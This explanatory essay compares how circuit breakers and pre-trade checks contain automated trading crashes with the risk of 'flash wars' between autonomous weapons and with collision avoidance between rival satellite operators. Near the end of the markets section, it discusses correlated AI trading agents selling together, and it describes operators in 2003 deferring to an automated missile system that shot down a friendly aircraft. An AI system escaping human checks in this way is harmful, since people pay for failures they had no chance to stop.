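Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. The rest took less than half an hour:

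- 2:32. A mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against losses on its shares. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
- 2:41 to 2:44. High-frequency firms, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, had built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. They now sold about 2,000, and the price fell 3% in four minutes.
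- 2:45:13 to 2:45:27. The high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, rapidly passing them back and forth, but ended up with only about 200 more than before. Standing offers to buy fell to $58 million, and the price dropped another 1.7%.
- 2:45:28. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-Mini trading for five seconds.
- 2:45:33. Trading resumed. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

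The fund's program reacted to heavy trading by selling faster, although much of the trading was the same contracts changing hands. A simplified model shows how this could run away. Suppose other traders account for *V* contracts a minute, the program sells *S*, and each contract it sells changes hands *m* times within the minute. In the next minute the program sells

0.09 × (*V* + *mS*)

With *V* at 20,000, the program's sales settle at about 2,000 contracts a minute if nobody resells them (*m* = 1) and about 3,300 if *m* is 5. If *m* is above 11, its sales grow every minute until it has nothing left to sell or something stops it.

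The pause interrupted this loop. One event cannot prove that the price would have kept falling without the pause, but the timing suggests it would have. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 or so after the pause, while prices were rising. The amount for sale was therefore only part of the problem, because buyers also needed a few seconds to return.

A pause that stopped everyone had helped the futures market, but the market for individual shares got worse just as futures recovered. Many firms had set their programs to pause after a sudden price move, and each firm then had to decide separately whether to return. Some staff suspected faulty data, while others feared that the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with half of a deal. Each pause was prudent, but so many firms withdrew that the share market lost its buyers. Some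 orders could trade only against placeholder quotes, which nobody had expected to use, at prices as low as a penny or as high as $100,000.

Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. After the close, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price.

Blame is still disputed. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies found that high-frequency programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in the United States to fraud and "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel. Prosecutors said he had spoofed the E-Mini market on the day of the crash.

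### The limits now in force

The first new rule came within weeks, in June 2010. It required all American exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). But the rule acted only after the price had moved. In 2013, according to the New York Stock Exchange, it was replaced by price bands, which prevent trades at extreme prices.

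The official LULD Plan (the letters stand for "limit up-limit down") sets each band at a percentage above and below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* states that exchanges may not trade outside it. The broker City Index gives the example of a large company's share at $25, with a band of 5%:

1. The share can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If someone mistakenly offers it at $15, nobody can buy it at that price.
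2. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not come back within 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes, according to TradingSim's *What is Limit Up*.
3. If the price instead drifts down until the five-minute average is $24.50, the lower limit moves to about $23.28.

Because the band moves with the price, it catches sudden falls but not slow ones. In a steady fall, the five-minute average is roughly the price two and a half minutes earlier, so the share hits the limit only if it loses about 5% in that time, or 2% a minute. On 6 May the E-Mini lost just over 5% in four and a half minutes. A share falling at that pace would have stayed inside its band, but the shares that fell to a penny would have hit their limits.

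A separate rule covers falls across the whole market. If the S&P 500 drops 7% below the previous day's close, all American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. The first two halts do not apply from 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the normal close.

The third safeguard works inside each firm. An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to check every order automatically before it reaches an exchange, and to block any that exceeds a preset credit limit or looks like a mistake. On 1 August 2012, a large trading firm called Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders because a technician had failed to install new software on one of its eight servers, which was still running old code. Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and the SEC later fined it $12 million for inadequate checks. Knight's rivals,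 whose software was working normally, had no duty to warn it and could profit by taking the other side of its bad trades.

### How the halts performed

On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the S&P 500 opened about 5% lower. The drop was too small to trigger a market-wide halt, but the price bands triggered more than 1,200 halts in fewer than 500 shares and funds. Many were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders could not work out what a fund was worth while some of its shares were not trading, so some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. The bands had been designed for single shares and did not account for the links between them.

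The market-wide halt had operated only once, in 1997, before the pandemic set it off four times in ten days:

| Date in 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The halts were meant to keep trading orderly. They did not stop prices from falling, and the market closed below the 7% trigger on three of the four days. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had apparently calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges wrote it about their own rules, with advice from trading firms such as Citadel Securities and Jane Street. An academic study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, was also favourable on balance. It found that prices became more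 volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

The most recent large test came in South Korea on 6 November 2026, when the country's main share index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8% within three minutes of the opening and the exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes. This was the tenth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The cause was investors' fear that the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would slow the building of AI data centres, not a runaway program. AP's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 had fallen 4.4% the day before, which was well short of the American trigger for a halt.

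A trading halt can give investors time to think, but it cannot remove good reasons to sell. The KOSPI was at about 6,212 when a halt began on 28 July, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). By the morning of 23 November, it had fallen by about a third, to 4,211.

Korea also has a limit aimed mainly at machines. When a related futures index stays down 5% for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading, in which computers place orders for many shares together, for five minutes. Other trading continues. The exchange used this "sidecar" on 23 November, for the second trading day in a row, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). A sidecar does not always stop the decline. On 28 July, the index still fell to the 8% trigger after the exchange had activated one.

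### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

The prospect of a trading halt could cause the price fall that the halt is meant to contain, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor must sell shares today to repay a loan. Selling at once would cost her 1% of their value. Waiting would cost her nothing if trading continued, but 3% if a halt locked her in. She should sell at once if she thinks the chance of a halt is above one-third. Her sale lowers the price and makes a halt more likely, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell.

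In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modeled how markets behave near a circuit breaker's trigger and compared the model's predictions with trading data. The data covered E-Mini trades from 2013 to 2020 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). As the market approached a trigger, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, sharp drops became more likely and trading increased.

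These patterns fit the theory, but the size of the fall could also explain them. A market 1 percentage point away from the first trigger has already fallen 6%, and markets are volatile during large falls whether or not a halt is near. Comparing similar falls before and after the 3:25 p.m. cut-off could help separate the two effects, because a 6% fall at 3:30 carries no risk of a 15-minute halt.

In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. Both triggers operated on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening, and China then abolished the system. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts had failed to stabilise the market and had delayed the adjustment of prices. Once trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall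 of only two percentage points would lock investors in until the next day.

The main reply to the claim that traders rush to trade before a halt comes from researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' international trade association. They found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts of March 2020. But three of those halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so traders had little time to rush. Only the halt of 18 March, which followed a slide of about two hours, is a fair test, and one case is not enough to settle the question.

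Both sides could be right about different markets. Investors have little to fear from a trigger on an ordinary bad day if prices reach it only in a disaster, but a trigger set close to normal price movements can alarm them often. Chen told Vereckey that volatile markets need wider limits and that regulators should look for direct signs of disorder as well as price falls. By that standard, Korea's trigger may now be too tight, since the market has reached it ten times in a year. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, suggests halting trading when volatility reaches a set level and shows that this would weaken the magnet effect.

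### Why competing firms accept the limits

A firm that stops trading while its rivals continue loses business to them. When an exchange halts trading, no firm can gain by continuing while the others wait. This removes the temptation to cheat that exists in a prisoner's dilemma, so nobody has to detect or deter cheating. This helps explain why Optiver, a trading firm, supports market-wide halts and wants similar coordination outside normal trading hours.

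Pausing trading on one exchange is not enough when traders can go to another. Before the 2010 flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange could slow trading in a share while it continued to trade normally elsewhere. The SEC therefore had to approve rules that applied to all the exchanges. Limits still differed between the futures and stock markets. In March 2020, overnight trading in E-Mini futures hit its limit at a 5% fall, while the stock exchanges' limit was 7%. CME later raised its overnight limit to 7%.

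Exchanges also record every order they receive, so investigators can reconstruct a day's trading to the second, as they did for the crash of 6 May. Regulators can then fine a firm, ban it or refer it for prosecution, although this can be slow. The authorities arrested Sarao almost five years after the crash.

Finally, the firms and exchanges test the market-wide halt four times a year, using simulated messages, without any firm having to show anyone its trading software. Preparations for a 2019 test revealed that the exchanges had different plans for reopening on the day after a 20% fall, according to the MWCB Working Group, and they fixed the mismatch before any real crash exposed it.

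### Many agents, few models

Newer AI agents could strain these arrangements. Hammond and colleagues reported in 2025 that groups of advanced agents were already trading assets worth millions of dollars. They worry that a few leading models may make the decisions for a vast number of agents that look independent. Those agents might interpret the same news the same way and sell at the same time.

Checks inside each firm would not catch this. If 1,000 firms each sold $4.1 million of futures within a few minutes, every order could pass its own firm's limit, yet the total would equal the $4.1 billion sale of 2010. Price bands and market-wide halts would still work, because they respond to prices rather than to the size of any one firm's orders. The researchers also suggest measures missing from the present rules, such as making systems return to an earlier strategy when their behaviour crosses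 a threshold, or staggering model updates. They base these suggestions mainly on theory and small experiments, and the 2026 halts in Seoul had causes that human investors understood well.

### What rival militaries have and lack

| Feature | In markets | Between rival militaries |
|---|---|---|
| Central operator | Exchanges receive and match orders | None |
| Agreed trigger | A published share index | No common measure of danger |
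| Simultaneous stop | All exchanges halt together | Each side must order its own forces to stop |
| Record of events | Regulators can obtain every order | Each side keeps its own recordings |
| Undoing mistakes | Exchanges can cancel trades | States can pay for a boat but cannot bring back the dead |
| Punishment | Fines, bans and prison | Protests, sanctions or retaliation |
| Checks before acting | The law requires them | Each side can impose them on its own craft |
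| Joint tests | Four a year | Possible without sharing software |

The lack of an operator is the most important gap, because most of the others follow from it. A hotline is a poor substitute because a call can be delayed, as the Russian warning call in Syria was in 2016, whereas the E-Mini pause needed no call. A limit like Korea's sidecar would be even harder for navies to copy, since an exchange can require firms to label program trades, but a captain usually cannot tell whether software is controlling the boat in front of him.

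Two features could transfer more easily. Rival navies could test a shared stop signal as exchanges do, by sending practice messages and confirming that each side's craft respond. They could do this without revealing how the craft make other decisions. Each navy could also build its own version of the pre-trade check, such as a limit on how many times a craft may fire before a person must approve more.

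### The idea of a "flash war"

In a flash war, autonomous weapons would trigger each other faster than people could intervene. Hammond and colleagues see the same kind of feedback loop in financial crashes and some military conflicts.

The comparison with markets does not always hold. Trading programs can exchange the same contracts thousands of times in seconds, but boats and missiles take time to travel, and a boat that has fired its missiles has to reload. Cyberattacks, or clashes between two groups of drones already within range of each other, come closer to the speed of a market. In other cases people would usually have minutes to intervene, but they might not use them. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft, killing both people aboard. Hammond and colleagues recount that the operators had a minute to override the system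 but trusted its assessment.

When a price falls far enough, somebody sees a bargain and buys, which is why a five-second trading pause was enough to stop the fall on 6 May 2010. Losses in a battle are more likely to bring demands for revenge, so a pause in fighting would help only if officers used it to find out what had happened or to contact the other side.

A pause is also less neutral in fighting than in trading. Every firm faces the same closed market, but a ceasefire favours whichever side has just gained ground or most needs to reload. If both sides knew that fighting would stop automatically after, say, the third lost boat, each would have a reason to strike hard before then, creating a military magnet effect. Russian and Syrian government troops rushed across the Euphrates in much the same way just before the 2017 boundary talks. A trigger based on signs of malfunction, such as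 a lost control link, would be harder to exploit than one based on losses, though a side could still fake a malfunction.

Limits on each side's own weapons avoid this problem because they do not depend on a shared trigger. Suppose two groups of ten armed boats meet, and each boat may fire once before a person must approve another shot. The two groups can fire at most 20 shots without human approval, however badly their software reacts to each other. If only one navy adopts the rule, its boats can fire only ten shots without approval, while the other side's can keep firing. The limit would be a serious handicap in a real attack, so a navy would probably exempt its missile defences, which have to fire quickly and repeatedly. The exemption would cover the fastest systems, including the kind that shot down the British aircraft in 2003.

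## Collision avoidance between rival satellite operators

No authority controls all the satellites in low Earth orbit, the region within about 2,000 km of the ground, the way an exchange controls trading. Satellites belonging to commercial and national rivals pass close to each other there every day, and many steer themselves. According to *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (Sayers, 2026), more than 18,000 satellites were in orbit in October 2026. Over 11,000 of them were active Starlink internet satellites, owned by the American company SpaceX. Amazon and several Chinese organisations are building competing networks.

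Operators avoid collisions mainly by sharing their satellites' positions and agreeing on which satellite will move. The main disputes so far arose because one operator did not know where another's satellite would go or could not reach the people in charge of it.

### How a satellite avoids a collision

An avoidance manoeuvre usually has five steps:

1. Tracking. The US military follows objects in orbit with radar and telescopes. Operators can also send it their satellites' predicted paths, which include planned engine burns that radar cannot foresee.
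2. Screening. A US Space Force squadron compares the paths and warns operators of close approaches.
3. Estimating the risk. The operator, or the satellite's own software, calculates the probability of a collision from the predicted miss distance and the uncertainty in both positions.
4. Applying a threshold. If the probability is above a level that the operator has chosen, the satellite prepares to move.
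5. The burn. The satellite fires its thrusters, often half an orbit ahead, because a small change in speed has its greatest effect on height at the opposite side of the orbit.

The burn can be tiny. Speeding up by *v* raises the far side of a nearly circular orbit by about 2*vT*/π, where *T* is the time the satellite takes to complete one orbit. At a height of about 320 km, *T* is roughly 5,450 seconds, so speeding up by 10 centimetres a second raises the far side by about 350 metres.

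The third step depends heavily on the quality of the data. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction across the approach, the probability of a collision is roughly

*P* ≈ *r*²/(2σ²) × e^(−*d*²/2σ²)

Here *d* is the predicted miss distance, σ (sigma) is the typical error in that prediction, and *r* is the two satellites' combined radius. With *r* at 10 metres, the formula gives these results:

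| Typical error (σ) | Probability if the forecast is a direct hit | Miss distance that triggers a move at 1 in 10,000 | Miss distance that triggers a move at 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1 in 200 | Below 280 m | Below 440 m |
| 1,000 m | 1 in 20,000 | Never | Below 3,200 m |

With poor data, an operator using the threshold of 1 in 10,000 would not move even if the forecast showed a direct hit. An operator using the lower threshold would move, but would also have to avoid about 50 times as many satellites as it would with good data, because the area it must keep clear grows with the square of the clearance distance.

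In its latest half-yearly report, SpaceX (2026) told the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, that its satellites move when the risk of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, whereas the industry standard is 1 in 10,000. The satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026, or about 1,140 a day. The total for the previous half-year was 148,696, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (2026).

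The number of avoidance manoeuvres can rise without orbit becoming more dangerous. SpaceX has added satellites, and de Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that it had also lowered the risk threshold for manoeuvring before an earlier increase. Most of the manoeuvres probably removed very little risk. If each of the 207,152 manoeuvres had avoided exactly the threshold risk of 0.0000003, skipping them all would have caused 0.06 collisions on average. The true figure could be much higher, because some approaches were far riskier than the threshold.

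### Deciding who moves

Two satellites can still collide even if both manoeuvre to avoid each other. Suppose satellite A is going to pass 50 metres above satellite B, and each operator raises its own satellite by 350 metres. The satellites will still pass 50 metres apart, but each operator will think it has solved the problem.

In the earlier example of two boats meeting head-on, both boats needed to make the same choice. Here, the safest result is for one satellite to move and the other to hold its path. Each operator would also rather the other moved, because burns use up fuel and shorten a satellite's working life. The payoffs might look like this, with A's first:

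| | B moves | B holds its path |
|---|---|---|
| A moves | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
| A holds its path | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a rule on who moves, each operator may wait for the other to use its fuel, or both may move at the last minute. A rule solves both problems. If the rule requires operator A to move and A expects operator B to hold, A's payoff is 2 for moving and 0 for holding, so A follows the rule even though it has to use its own fuel. The collision regulations determine which ship gives way, but satellites have no general right-of-way rule.

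In March 2021, NASA and SpaceX agreed on which of them should move when their spacecraft risk colliding, SatNews (2021) reported. Under their *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement*, Starlink satellites move and NASA's spacecraft keep to their planned paths unless SpaceX tells NASA otherwise. If a Starlink satellite cannot move, for example because its thrusters have failed, the NASA spacecraft has to move instead. SpaceX sends its satellites' predicted paths at least three times a day and reports any satellites that can no longer manoeuvre. If NASA needs to change a path in an emergency, it tries to give at least eight hours' warning.

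NASA and SpaceX are partners, so the agreement shows that the rule is practical but not that rivals would accept it. SpaceX also had particular reasons to agree to make the avoidance maneuvers, since its satellites already avoided collisions automatically and the FCC requires it to work with NASA on safety.

SpaceX divides the job differently with operators whose satellites cross Starlink's orbits. The other operator is responsible for moving its satellite while the approach is still a long way off, and SpaceX takes over closer to the time. SpaceX can therefore still act if the other operator does nothing, and the two companies do not have to negotiate every approach. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the latest half-year. An operator that waits until the collision risk reaches 1 in 10,000 rarely has to act, because SpaceX is more cautious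 and has usually moved already. This works as an informal rule under which SpaceX does most of the maneuvering.

### What airliners do, and how it failed

Airliners have solved the same problem with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). About once a second, each aircraft's unit sends a query to the other's transponder and estimates how soon the two aircraft will meet. When less than a minute remains, one unit instructs its pilots to climb and the other instructs its pilots to descend. The units exchange their choices by radio so that the instructions are complementary. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher identification number reverses its instruction, a rule that favours neither airline and requires no discussion.

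On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane were flying towards each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the planes' onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

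The two TCAS units had given compatible instructions, but the controller did not know what those instructions were, and international rules did not state clearly enough whether TCAS or the controller took priority. Regulators later stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

Satellite operators usually have hours to decide which satellite should move, but they can still fail to coordinate. If an operator promises by email not to maneuver but forgets to switch off its satellite's automatic avoidance, the satellite may move into the path that the other operator has chosen. Operators therefore need to make sure that their software, as well as their staff, follows any agreement on who moves.

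### Europe's 2019 manoeuvre

On 2 September 2019 the European Space Agency (ESA) moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus out of the way of the satellite Starlink 44. It was ESA's first manoeuvre to avoid a satellite in a large constellation.

According to ESA (2019), its staff contacted SpaceX on 28 August, five days before the approach, and SpaceX replied within a day that it did not plan to act. The estimated risk passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 the next evening and had reached about 1 in 1,000 by Sunday, 1 September. ESA then sent commands to raise Aeolus by 350 metres. The thrusters fired between 10:14 and 10:18 on Monday, about 45 minutes before the predicted approach.

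The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night* reports that SpaceX said the collision risk was only 1 in 50,000 when it decided not to move Starlink 44. SpaceX said a bug in its paging system then stopped the operator on duty from seeing messages about the increased risk, and that it would otherwise have worked out with ESA which satellite should move. It was also a holiday weekend in the United States, and SpaceX had not enabled automatic avoidance on the satellite, which it was lowering as a test.

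Aeolus had no right of way over Starlink 44, and ESA's head of space safety, Holger Krag, said that no one was at fault, although one news report claimed that SpaceX had "refused" to move. SpaceX's early reply was useful because ESA could plan its burn knowing that Starlink 44 would stay on course. But ESA was relying on a five-day-old message. If SpaceX's operator had seen the later warnings and moved Starlink 44 without telling ESA, both satellites might have dodged. Krag and SpaceX's David Goldstein agreed afterwards that operators could not keep settling such cases by email.

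### China's complaint about its space station

The Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations reported in *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities* (3 December 2021) that China's crewed space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites. The station first moved on 1 July, after Starlink-1095 had descended from about 555 km to 382 km, close to the station's height of about 390 km. It moved again on 21 October, when Starlink-2305 was manoeuvring continuously. China said it could not rule out a collision because it did not know the satellite's "manoeuvre strategy". It reminded other states that the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for their companies' activities in space.

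The United States replied in January 2022 that neither approach had met its criteria for an emergency warning, and that it knew of no attempt by China to contact it before the note. According to SpaceNews, China's foreign ministry said that Chinese officials had emailed several times and received no answer. The ministry added that the United States was in no position to set the threshold for a warning by itself. Two outside experts told Breaking Defense that China was right about the threshold. One of them, Brian Weeden, said that commercial operators also use different thresholds.

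The astronomer Jonathan McDowell confirmed both approaches and both of the station's burns from US tracking data, according to SpaceNews. The October pass appears to have come within three kilometres of the station. COMSPOC, a company that tracks satellites, found that Starlink accounted for only about 7% of close approaches to the station. Most involved debris, some of it from China's 2007 anti-satellite test.

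The two governments' accounts of the danger are easier to reconcile than their accounts of the emails. American analysts could calculate that the satellites would probably miss. Chinese controllers did not know what Starlink-2305 would do next, so they were much less certain, and they had three people aboard the station. Moving the station was sensible even if the real risk was small. SpaceX could have removed most of the uncertainty by telling the Chinese controllers its plans, but a SpaceX vice president, Bill Gerstenmaier, had said that November, "We don't know exactly who to contact on the Chinese side". The company passed its information to the State Department and did not know what happened to it next.

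The dispute produced one improvement when China began publishing the station's basic orbit in February 2022, which let other operators see at least roughly where it was. China still repeated the charge in a later complaint about the growth of American constellations, which China in Space describes in *China Lodges Informal Complaint Against Starlink, U.S. Commercial Satellite Constellations*.

### The close approach of December 2025

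On 10 December 2025 the Chinese company CAS Space launched nine satellites on a Kinetica 1 rocket. Two days later one of them passed about 200 metres from Starlink-6079, at an altitude of 560 km. Michael Nicolls, who runs Starlink's engineering, complained that as far as SpaceX knew nobody had coordinated the launch with operators of existing satellites (Wall, 2025, *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says*). CAS Space answered that it had chosen its launch time to avoid known objects, as its rules require, and that the approach, if confirmed, had come nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, when its mission was over. It offered to help and called for renewed cooperation between Chinese and American space companies.

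McDowell's newsletter, Jonathan's Space Report, supports parts of both accounts. The close approach happened two days after launch, which is later than launch companies usually check, but US tracking data came too late for the Starlink satellite to move. Responsibility had therefore passed from the launch company to the satellites' owners before anyone had published reliable paths for the satellites. The one that came close may have belonged to the United Arab Emirates.

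This gap is not only a Chinese problem. In its July 2026 report, SpaceX listed 22 cases in which a Starlink satellite failed to reduce a risk as intended:

- Twelve involved objects that radar had tracked poorly.
- Five involved newly launched satellites. Three of these came from the Kinetica 1 launch, and two from launches of the Electron, a rocket built by the American company Rocket Lab.
- Three happened because the US website that distributes warnings was temporarily down.
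- Two involved manoeuvring satellites. The operator of one had published an inaccurate path, and the Russian operator of the other had published none.

SpaceX's own figures work out to about one failure for every 9,400 manoeuvres. Few other operators have to publish theirs, so nobody can say whether SpaceX's rivals do better.

### Chinese–American contacts

For years, when NASA expected a close approach with a Chinese satellite, it sent its Chinese counterpart a note saying that NASA would move its satellite and China should hold still. It often got no reply. In one case China moved its satellite anyway, which could have led to a collision if both satellites had dodged the same way.

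On 1 October 2025 the Chinese space agency initiated contact with NASA about a close approach between two satellites, proposing that NASA hold still while China moved. Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, said this was "the first time that's ever happened", according to The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety*. The message showed that China could now detect such approaches for itself, and it settled which side would move. *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* explains that an American law, the Wolf Amendment, prevents most direct dealings between NASA and Chinese state bodies, which makes this exchange a notable exception.

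A more ordinary obstacle for companies is not knowing how to reach other operators. Amazon's Josef Koller estimated in 2025 that 1,500 working satellites passed through his network's orbits and that Amazon had contact details for the operators of only half. When his team phoned one Korean operator about a possible collision, the person who answered said he had not ordered anything from Amazon. Peng Zhang of GalaxySpace, a Chinese company planning a constellation, also said he did not know whom to call. He wanted a code of conduct, while the Americans mainly wanted a list of contacts. SpaceX and Amazon, which compete for the same customers, already exchange predicted paths, and Amazon said it also shares its manoeuvre plans.

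### What changed in 2026

SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a free warning service that the company announced in January 2026. Starlink satellites together carry nearly 30,000 star trackers, cameras that use the positions of stars to work out which way a satellite is pointing. The cameras also photograph passing objects, and SpaceX combines the sightings to calculate the objects' orbits. It can send warnings within minutes, while the usual process takes several hours.

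In an example SpaceX gives from late 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another company's satellite, whose operator did not share its path. Five hours before the approach, the other satellite made an unannounced burn that cut the expected distance to about 60 metres. Stargaze detected the change, and within an hour the Starlink satellite had planned a manoeuvre to avoid it.

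SpaceX opened its Stargaze collision-warning service to outside operators on 25 August, according to *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026). Operators must submit their own satellites' predicted paths to receive warnings, which rewards them directly for sharing. But a Chinese operator would have to send its data to an American competitor and trust the warnings it got back, which may be harder to accept than a neutral exchange. Several independent national and regional tracking systems already exist, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *OSC & EUSST Study Opportunities for International SSA Information Sharing*. Operators could therefore also compare warnings from more than one system.

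The service has not yet closed the gap in path sharing. SpaceX said in October that Starlink had encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites during 2026, and that only about half of their operators shared flight paths. Over six months, it counted about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). At a congress in Turkey, Nicolls showed a chart of organisations that do not share their paths. Chinese and Russian organisations stood out, but Sayers reports that the chart also included some from the United States, Europe and Japan.

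### Why rivals share at all

Fragments from a collision in orbit can stay up for years and hit other satellites, including those of whoever caused the collision. In May 2019 two abandoned rocket stages passed within 87 metres of each other, and one specialist estimated that a collision would have doubled the number of catalogued objects. A government that harassed a rival's satellites as China has harassed American patrols would risk a collision that could endanger its own satellites for years. The Chinese pilots off Hainan risked their lives and aircraft, but wreckage from a crash would not have stayed in the air to endanger later patrols.

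Sharing a position also gives away little, because radar and telescopes can find most satellites anyway. "You cannot really hide in space," said Agnieszka Lukaszczyk of Planet, an American company that photographs the Earth. Other operators need to know only where a satellite will be, not what it is for. A navy gives away much more when it discloses a submarine's position.

Telescopes cannot detect future burns. If a military announced when its reconnaissance satellite would change orbit, a rival might learn when to hide its equipment. This could explain some of the missing data, though Sayers found no official reason for the secrecy. Faster tracking makes the secrecy less useful, because others may now notice a hidden burn within an hour or so. Sharing burn plans also helps other operators save fuel on avoidance burns, because they know more precisely where the satellite will be.

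But the risk is unequal. SpaceX has by far the most satellites to lose, which helps explain why it moves them so readily and shares its collision warnings for free. China's interest in avoiding collisions is growing as it launches its own constellations, much as the Soviet Union's interest in safe navigation grew with its merchant fleet. The Space Review suggested this growing interest and a sincere concern for safety as possible reasons for China's new openness in 2025.

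Larger Chinese fleets will also make it harder to rely on the informal habit of leaving the move to Starlink. SpaceSail, a Chinese company, plans more than 10,000 satellites. If they dodge automatically at a threshold as low as SpaceX's, both fleets will often move in response to the same close approach. The operators would then need an explicit rule about which satellite moves, but SpaceX complained in its July report that Chinese operators often share neither their satellites' paths nor a contact address.
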